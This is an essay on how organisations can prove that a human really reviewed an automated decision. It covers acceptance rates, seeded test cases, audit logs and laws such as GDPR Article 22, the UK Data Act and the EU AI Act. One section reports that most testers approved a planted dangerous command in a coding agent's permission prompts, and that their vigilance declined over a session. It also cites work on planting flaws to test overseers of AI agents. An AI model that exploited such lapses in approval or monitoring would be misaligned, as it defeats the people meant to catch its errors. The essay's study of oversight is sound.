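The second group may make the same mistake as the tool about four-weekly pay, in which case the auditor will count the £3,180 demand as correct. At least one member should know about unusual pay patterns, and the auditor could ask employers about a few of the cases.

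The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance for auditing AI systems, tells organisations to log every override with the reasons for it. Such a log would give this auditor the 60 and the 90. The guidance also recommends testing the process on a sample of decisions, but the sample would reveal the other 340 only if it included acceptances.

### What an acceptance rate can prove

The officers accepted 98.5% of the recommendations, which sounds like rubber-stamping. But the tool was right 96% of the time, so a perfect reviewer would have accepted 96%. The gap between a perfect review and this one is only 2.5 percentage points, and officers can have exactly the same acceptance rate while doing much better or much worse:

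| Kind of review | Accepted | Errors caught (of 400) | Right recommendations rejected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| 150 rejected at random | 98.5% | 6 | 144 | 538 |
| The agency's officers | 98.5% | 60 | 90 | 430 |
| 150 rejected, all of them wrong | 98.5% | 150 | 0 | 250 |
| Perfect | 96% | 400 | 0 | 0 |

Once the auditor knows the tool's error rate, however, the acceptance rate limits how good the review can have been. Officers who rejected 150 recommendations can't have caught more than 150 errors, so at least 250 got past them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes rules for human oversight of AI in software security, suggests a similar comparison between a reviewer's override rate and the machine's measured error rate, and concludes that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not really reviewing. That is fair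 over thousands of cases but not over a few dozen, because if the tool is wrong 4% of the time, a run of 50 recommendations has a 13% chance of containing no errors.

Published acceptance rates seldom come with an error rate, and several of them are less informative than they look.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could change the result, but early statistics suggested that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Yet in an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks rarely changed results because they mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned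 a change. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

The statistics may have missed some disagreement. Clerks had to match people's answers to fixed options, including 22 for the main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who expected the system to give the wrong result could have picked a different option, and the system would have recorded the new result as accepted. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled against the way it had been set up in law.

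Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported abuse by a partner will be attacked again. The score helps determine her protection, and officers accept it about 95% of the time. The Star (2024), carrying a New York Times investigation, attributes this figure to officials, and Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* also reports it. But AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) traces it to a 2014 study, so it may be much older than the recent coverage suggests. Both Eticas and AlgorithmWatch say officers could raise a score. If they couldn't lower one, the 95% would include cases where an officer thought the score was too high but had to accept it.

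A wrong score can have terrible consequences. According to Spain's Interior Ministry, 8% of the women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, reported being harmed again. In a judicial review of 98 killings by current or former partners, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. But these figures do not show how often the officers should have overridden the score, because a low score means only that an attack is unlikely, and some women whose scores were reasonable on the evidence will still be attacked.

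The score also seems to have had some predictive value. In late 2024, about 85% of the women in active cases had ratings that indicated little risk, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). If the score had been meaningless, about 83 of the 98 women killed would have had such ratings, not 55. The comparison is rough because the killings go back to 2007. To test the officers' judgment, an auditor would have to find files in which the evidence at the time pointed to a higher risk than the score did, and count how often officers raised it. VioGén 2, which the government announced in January 2025, can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk and prompts police for more information, so the old acceptance rate may not apply to it.

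Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

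When Claude Code instead presents a plan for approval, users reject 39% of the plans, though they may do so because they want something different rather than because they have spotted a danger. The contrast makes habit a plausible explanation for the 97%, but Anthropic needed a different kind of test to find out whether people were reading the requests.

### Seeded cases

The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

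Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, but the decline during a session is hard to explain by that alone. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes a similar effect in his own research, where people who came to rely on a system's direct answers became worse at noticing even obvious errors. He wants governments to test whether officials can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system.

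The benefits agency's auditor therefore spreads 40 seeded cases across the working day. Their errors should resemble the tool's real mistakes, such as double-counting four-weekly wages. Officers catch 6 of the 40, again 15%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval (the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from roughly 7% to 29%. The auditor can say that officers miss most errors of this kind, but not whether they catch one in four or one in twelve. Narrowing the range to about five percentage points either way would take around 200 seeded cases.

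Results for one person are even weaker evidence. Suppose J.M. sees five seeded cases and misses them all. An officer who normally catches 15% of errors would miss all five 44% of the time, so J.M. may be no worse than anyone else.

An officer can also catch errors by rejecting everything that looks odd. The auditor should therefore add cases that look just as odd but have a correct recommendation, and count how many of those the officers reject. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also pairs its planted faults with matching cases that have no fault.

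When officers miss a seeded case, the auditor can use the log to help find out why. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model that reviewed financial drafts containing one wrong figure. The model caught about a third of the errors with one look-up and all of them with nine. Whenever it opened the line that exposed an error, it corrected the error. People may well behave differently, but the auditor can still check whether an officer opened the record that exposed the error. If J.M. missed the error without opening the wage file, J.M. may need more time. If J.M. opened the file and still missed it, the agency should look at the training or the screen.

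Such tests of human reviewers seem to be rare, even at the companies that build the most advanced AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws in the work of AI agents at these companies and notes that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what automated monitors flag.

### Objections to testing reviewers

Officers who know about a time test can wait before they click. A compulsory four-minute delay would take up 667 hours of officers' time for every 10,000 cases, whether or not anyone read a file. The auditor should never set a target for time, and should use unusually fast or uniform times only to choose which cases to decide again. Officers can't improve their catch rate by waiting, but they could try to recognise the seeded cases, for instance by warning each other about a claimant who doesn't exist. The auditor therefore has to keep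 changing those cases.

Monitoring can also be intrusive. A manager could easily turn the results into something like Cigna's scorecards, so the auditor can report them by team. Officers would have good reason to resent being tricked, but the agency can tell them in advance that it uses seeded cases without saying which ones. The log already contains the times, so the auditor doesn't need cameras or keystroke records. If the catch rate is low, D.A. should first look at the workload.

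However, complete anonymity would go too far. If one officer has been accepting everything for months, the claimants need someone to find out and reopen those cases. The ICO expects organisations to be able to review decisions again if they discover a rogue reviewer. The auditor could keep the names separately and look them up only when an officer's results are too poor to be bad luck.

A seeded case could do harm if an officer accepted it and the system sent someone a false demand. Anthropic avoided this kind of harm by changing only the text its testers saw, so approving the request never ran the dangerous command. The benefits agency could use invented claimants, or copies of closed cases with the names changed, and block the letter before an officer sees the case. It should also keep these cases out of its statistics and out of any data it uses to adjust the tool. After the test, the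 log should identify them as seeded, or a later investigator might conclude that J.M. had approved a real demand for a debt that never existed.

The 40 cases would take officers less than seven hours even if they checked each one fully. A benefits office can easily spare that time, but spending it on tests in a busy hospital could delay patients' treatment. Hospitals might do better to run such tests with old scans outside normal shifts, though staff may then be more alert than usual.

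Some quick approvals are sound. If the agency paid someone the same sum twice on the same day, an officer can confirm the mistake in 8 seconds. Better screens can also save time. In the last of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster, with no meaningful effect on their accuracy. It also made them more confident, which is a reason not to treat confidence as evidence of a better review. For each type of case, the auditor can test whether quick approvals are sound by having a second group decide a sample of them again. If hardly any are wrong, officers don't need to spend longer on that type of case.

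*Builder, Defender, Breaker* goes further and argues that approving every action at high volume catches fewer errors than letting the machine act within set limits and auditing a sample afterwards. The agency's figures don't support this directly. The 22 hours that officers spent would cover about 133 full checks of ten minutes each, which would find only about five errors, compared with the 60 that officers caught. The sample would be more useful only if those five errors exposed a fault that could be corrected. If two of them involved four-weekly wages, for example, R.K. could correct the pay rule and prevent every later error of that kind. Until then, wrong demands would go out to people whose cases nobody had checked, so the agency would need a quick way to withdraw a letter and refund the money. The log should record those demands as automatic decisions under R.K.'s rule, without J.M.'s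 name.

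## What the law requires the record to prove

Suppose the claimant takes the £3,180 demand to a regulator. The agency replies that an officer decided her case, and the regulator asks for proof. Under most of the laws below, the agency, not J.M., has to supply it. The agency may have to show that J.M. had a real influence on the result, or only that the software kept a log. American health insurers may have to show that a doctor used independent judgement. The agency is British, but British law on this point grew out of the EU's, and courts in the EU have done the most to work out what counts as a real human decision.

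### Article 22 and token reviewers

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision, so organisations have a reason to involve someone like J.M. before the letter goes out.

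In joint guidelines revised in 2018, European regulators warn that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". A person who routinely applies the software's result without influencing it does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

Under the guidelines, organisations should use their impact assessments to record the degree of human involvement, but they don't have to record each decision. The need for a record of each decision comes from Article 5 of the GDPR, under which an organisation is responsible for following the regulation's basic principles and must be "able to demonstrate compliance", as quoted in the ICO's *Documentation*. In 2019 the ICO applied this thinking to reviewers. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision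 making* (2019) describes the ICO's view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. J.M.'s original entry shows only that J.M. agreed with the system.

### SCHUFA: looking behind the formal decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

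The Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led the lender to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would know, but could refuse to answer because it hadn't made the decision.

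The benefits agency and the supplier of its tool could each send the claimant to the other in the same way. After SCHUFA, an EU agency in this position could not rely on the officer's name at the end of the process, because a court could look at what usually happens after the tool recommends recovery.

The ruling's implications for a careful reviewer are less clear. Officers who examine every file and agree with a good tool 96% of the time also produce outcomes that closely follow its recommendations. The Court did not say how much independent thought would take a decision outside Article 22. An organisation that wants to argue that its decisions fall outside the article will need evidence of how its staff reached them.

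A later ruling, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), concerned a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. To give such an explanation, the benefits agency would have to know which version of the pay rule it had used on the claimant's wages.

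### What Uber could not show

Uber accused four drivers of fraud and deactivated their accounts. When the drivers asked for information about the decisions, Uber answered that Article 22 did not apply, because a specialist team had examined the evidence under an internal protocol and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account.

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account, which it thought the drivers had not sufficiently contested. In a parallel case, the same court ordered Uber's rival Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) write that this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

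On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected much the same description from Uber. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that Uber relied on having a "human in the loop", but the court found the reviews to be only a symbolic act. Uber had not explained enough about what its reviewers knew or what qualified them to judge. There had also been no personal contact with the drivers, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*. In *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati concludes from the case that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

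Uber's evidence failed because it described how reviews were supposed to happen. A protocol requiring two people to agree does not show what either of them read about a particular driver, or why they believed he had cheated. A second name beside J.M.'s would not show this either. Uber could have offered the reviewers' training records, the material they saw on each driver, and the reasons they gave at the time.

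The court considered each of the four drivers' cases separately. BDK Advokati notes that three of them won, while the fourth had not sufficiently shown that Uber was wrong to refuse his request. A company can therefore win one case and lose another under the same procedure, which is a good reason to keep evidence about each decision.

In the Ola appeal, the court also treated calculating a driver's "fraud probability score" as an automated decision. Metikoš (2023) writes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, an annotation of all three appeal rulings, that the court granted most of the drivers' requests for information about both companies' algorithms.

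Lawyers still debate which side had to prove what in the Uber cases. A claimant in a Dutch civil case normally has to prove the facts behind the claim, but a driver can't know what happened inside Uber's fraud team. Slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a Dutch law blog, raise the question of whether one of the rulings partly reversed the burden of proof. In practice, the Court of Appeal expected Uber to support its claim with more than a general description. A court that treated the benefits agency the same way would not expect the claimant to prove what J.M. did in those eight seconds.

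The drivers did not get their explanations immediately after winning. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied with the order for two drivers. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union that backed the case.

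### The fine of €825 million

The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 for decisions that it says were made without human involvement. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or poor customer ratings. Drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently. The investigation began with complaints from 171 drivers in France. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

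Uber disputes this, saying that it never automated permanent deactivations and that its policies include human reviews and a chance to challenge decisions. According to Newsbeast's Greek news report *Ολλανδία*, Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers across Europe for low ratings in 2021. By 8 October 2026 Uber had appealed, and no court had given a final judgment.

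The appeal may depend on evidence like that in the 2023 case. If people did review the permanent deactivations, records made at the time should help Uber show it. A policy that provides for reviews would be weaker evidence, for the reasons the Court of Appeal gave. A foundation has also brought a collective claim that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention (*Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*).

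Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed restructuring it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive. She describes it as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

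An agency whose reviewers do nothing meaningful can therefore still act lawfully in many cases, but it must treat its decisions as automated. It must tell the claimant about the decision, let her make representations and contest the result, and give her access to a human on request. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as the health records in a disability claim.

The Act does not define "meaningful". It requires only that people assessing involvement consider how far the decision depended on profiling. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations declaring that a particular kind of involvement is or isn't meaningful, so a future government could in principle decide that a click like J.M.'s is enough.

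For now, the most detailed account is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which the regulator updated on 31 March. The draft says a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the assessment can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
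- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria every time they decide about a person, and tells organisations to record how the human was involved. Few legal texts come closer to requiring a record of the reviewer's judgement. J.M.'s original entry might show that J.M. could influence the outcome, if the screen had a working "reject" button, but it gives no evidence on the other criteria. R.K.'s work on the pay rule can't supply that evidence, because the ICO says that designing a system does not count as involvement in the decisions it later makes.

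Occasional spot checks are also not enough under the draft, because unchecked cases have no human involvement. An agency could still let its tool issue demands without review and audit a sample afterwards, but every demand outside the sample would be an automated decision that needs the safeguards.

The agency would probably fail if it argued instead that the recovery tool makes no decision because it only follows fixed rules. The ICO does say that a system that merely applies a rule that a human has set may not be making a decision, as when a business chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. But the recovery tool analyses a claimant's wages to work out whether she owes money, and the ICO's examples of automated decisions include a system that evaluates entitlement to benefits by profiling people. If the argument succeeded, the agency would have to say that R.K. had decided the claimant's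 case before anyone looked at it.

In its work on recruitment, the ICO found that most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates. But these employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when many people applied. The ICO concluded that they were often making solely automated decisions in practice. It told them to involve a person meaningfully in every candidate's case or apply the safeguards for such decisions.

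None of this guidance has the force of a statute, and it was still a consultation draft in June 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO must also write a statutory code that courts will have to take into account, but that the code isn't expected to take effect until 2027. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the code was still to come in November.

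The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A "reject" button on J.M.'s screen would be enough to pass this test, even if J.M. never read a file.

An agency that satisfies Article 22A may still have more to prove. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI, London's local government technology office, points out that public bodies can owe duties of review and transparency under other laws. For example, the claimant could argue in court that the agency applied its pay rule so rigidly that it never considered her circumstances.

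### The AI Act: logs of the system, and who oversees it

The EU's AI Act regulates logs directly, but its rules mostly concern what the machine does. The Act covers "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. It probably wouldn't cover the agency's tool even if the agency were in France or Germany, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. It would be more likely to cover a tool that had learned from past overpayments.

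Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The recorded events must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and check how it is working. Under Article 19, the provider (the company that makes the system or sells it under its name) keeps the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the deployer, which here would be the benefits agency. Other laws may require longer storage, and the agency would be wise to keep its logs longer anyway. Six months might have been too short in the Cigna blood-test dispute, which ended seven months after the test.

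A log could meet Article 12 without recording J.M.'s reasons. Suppose it records that the tool started at 02:40, used version 4 of its model, read the wage file and produced a recommendation at 02:41. An engineer could use this to find out whether the model had failed, but it would not help anyone judge whether J.M. had noticed. That would require a record of what the reviewer saw, believed and did with the output, which Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not generally require.

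Article 14 requires providers to build systems that people can oversee effectively. The overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If D.A. allowed eight seconds a case, the staffing plan would be better evidence of a breach than J.M.'s log. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* reads the Act as requiring oversight that is "substantive rather than merely procedural", and advises businesses to document any human review.

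Article 86 may force the agency to record more than Article 12 does. It lets a person significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If the agency recorded only "accepted", it could describe the system's role but would have to reconstruct the main elements of the decision.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. The log must record the period of use, the database searched, the input that produced the match and who verified it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the two-person rule on the ground that it is disproportionate, so the rule may not cover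 many of the cases in which a mistake does the most harm.

The rule prevents the file from naming only one officer, but it does not require either verifier to record what they compared. If the second verifier can see that the first has confirmed the match, the requirement to verify "separately" may have little effect. A careful deployer would hide the first answer from the second verifier and log the time of each answer.

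These duties have also been delayed. Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. The 2026 Omnibus on AI moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including benefits, recruitment and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

### Who may refuse care

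Some American states go beyond requiring human involvement and specify who must make a decision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use software when reviewing whether care is medically necessary, but only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may deny, delay or modify care on that ground. The professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The software may not base its determination solely on group data, which would be a problem for a tool that stops payment because similar patients had gone home by then.

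A separate California rule requires the insurer to give the treating doctor the name and telephone number of the professional responsible for a refusal. This makes that professional answerable, because the doctor can call and ask for the reasons, which would be hard to explain without having opened the file.

Arizona's HB 2175, passed in 2025 and effective from July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Cigna's batches of 50 rejections would be hard to reconcile with these requirements, as would simply signing a junior colleague's recommendation, because the rule covers recommendations from people as well as software.

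Texas's SB 815, also from 2025, bans using an automated decision system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Its definition includes systems that only recommend a decision, though insurers may still use them for administrative support and fraud detection. A log entry showing that software recommended refusal and a doctor accepted eight seconds later would therefore be evidence against the insurer. Texas insurers could then have a reason to keep the software's recommendation out of the log, just as Axon worried about "disclosure headaches" from stored drafts. Leaving it out should be riskier, however, because the law lets the state's insurance commissioner inspect an insurer's use of such systems at any time.

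All three states regulate refusals and leave insurers much freer to automate approvals. Roughly the reverse was true of the Home Office's IPIC tool, where caseworkers had to give reasons only for sparing someone. The American approach seems better because it requires the most thought for decisions that may harm someone.

State insurance law mostly doesn't apply to Medicare Advantage, the program in the nH Predict case, or to employers that pay for their staff's care themselves. Federal rules require Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. In 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare told these insurers they could not end post-hospital care based on a predicted length of stay alone.

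It also isn't clear how an inspector would tell independent judgement from a quick signature. None of the three state laws sets a minimum review time or requires the doctor to record a view before seeing the software's answer. An insurer could adopt both measures voluntarily and also test its reviewers with seeded cases, which would give it evidence to present if a patient sued.

### Apparent and actual involvement

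*Strange Loops* (2019), by Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser, offers a useful way to compare these laws. It separates two questions that people often confuse: whether a human actually has authority over a decision, and whether a human appears to have it. The answers match when, for example, an officer studies a file and signs the letter, or a letter truthfully states that software made the decision. They differ when a person appears to make a decision that software actually makes, or when hidden workers do a job that a company presents as automatic.

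They argue that a mismatch makes it harder for individuals to decide how to deal with a system and for the public to govern automation. In the benefits case, if the claimant believes that J.M. studied her file, she may spend weeks trying to persuade J.M. that she was honest. If she knew that software had applied a rule, she might ask what the rule was and look for other people paid every four weeks. Voters can't object to automated debt recovery if the agency says that officers make all the decisions.

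GDPR guidance, the UK Act and the state health laws are all meant to make organisations prove that a person was actually involved in the decision. The test for British intelligence services can be met with something close to the appearance of involvement. Most of the AI Act's logging rules require records of how the system operated, not of human involvement.

An agency that can't afford real reviews could avoid the mismatch by telling the claimant that the decision was automatic and giving her the safeguards in Article 22C. She would lose the comfort of thinking that someone had read her file, but she would know to ask for a person to read it.

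### Do these duties reward paperwork?

An agency could respond by adding a box marked "I considered all relevant factors" and having J.M. tick it 300 times a day. If courts accepted the ticks as proof, the law would mainly reward organisations for completing forms.

The Amsterdam District Court's 2021 ruling and the wording of some of the rules give this worry some support. Uber won in that ruling with a description of its procedure. The AI Act's system logs can be complete even if reviewers do nothing, and an insurer could add a sentence about individual circumstances to every refusal.

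But in the decisions since then, a general claim that a person decides has not settled the matter. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice looked at how lenders used the score, even though the lender formally made the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal asked who Uber's reviewers were and what they had done. The ICO was not satisfied when employers had managers click on each rejection.

Paperwork has also counted against companies that relied on it. Part of the lawsuit against UnitedHealth survived because the insurer's own policy documents made promises about who would decide. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit over Cigna's PxDx system continue. The patients' plans in that case had also promised that a medical director would decide. Neither company has lost at trial, but both must now prove they kept their promises to patients.

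These cases mostly involve records that were missing or too general. They don't test the harder case, in which an agency has a specific and plausible reason for every decision, but the officers who wrote the reasons never opened the files. A court could discover that only by comparing the reasons with timestamps, staffing plans and the wage data. The order for documents in the UnitedHealth case shows that an American court can obtain much of this evidence, but few claimants reach that stage. The Uber drivers had the support of a union and a campaign group, and still waited two years for the appeal. A well-written boilerplate reason might end the dispute for someone contesting £3,180 alone.

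The duties probably reward paperwork when nobody investigates closely. A regulator could reduce this advantage by asking for test results as well as individual log entries. If an agency recorded 10,000 good reasons but its officers caught only 15% of seeded errors, the regulator would know not to take the reasons at face value.

### The benefits entry under each law

The table compares J.M.'s original eight-second entry with the rewritten one, in which J.M. recorded a first view, cited the wage payments, raised a doubt and had the letter held. So that each law applies, the table assumes that the tool learns from data (for the AI Act) and that J.M. is a suitably qualified doctor refusing care (for the state laws).

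| Law | What the organisation must show | Is the original "accepted" enough? | Is the rewritten entry enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A competent person with authority really influenced the decision, or an exception applies | No | Probably, with proof of J.M.'s training and authority |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Meaningful human involvement, or the safeguards for automated decisions | No, so the agency needs the safeguards | Probably, on the ICO's draft criteria |
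| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 (logs) | The system records relevant events, and the provider and deployer keep the logs | Possibly, if the system's own events are there too | Possibly, on the same condition; J.M.'s reasons go further than these articles ask |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (oversight) | People can oversee the system and have the competence, training, authority and support to do it | No | Not alone; D.A.'s staffing plan and test results matter more |
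| AI Act, Article 14(5) (if the tool matched faces) | Two qualified people separately verified the match, and the log identifies them | No, it names one person | No, for the same reason |
| California, SB 1120 | A qualified professional considered the provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | No | Only if the reasons cover all of these |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | The medical director reviewed the denial individually and used independent judgement | No | Probably; the first view is the best evidence |
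| Texas, SB 815 | No automated system made the refusal, even partly | No, and it suggests a breach | Doubtful, because J.M. saw the tool's recommendation before accepting |
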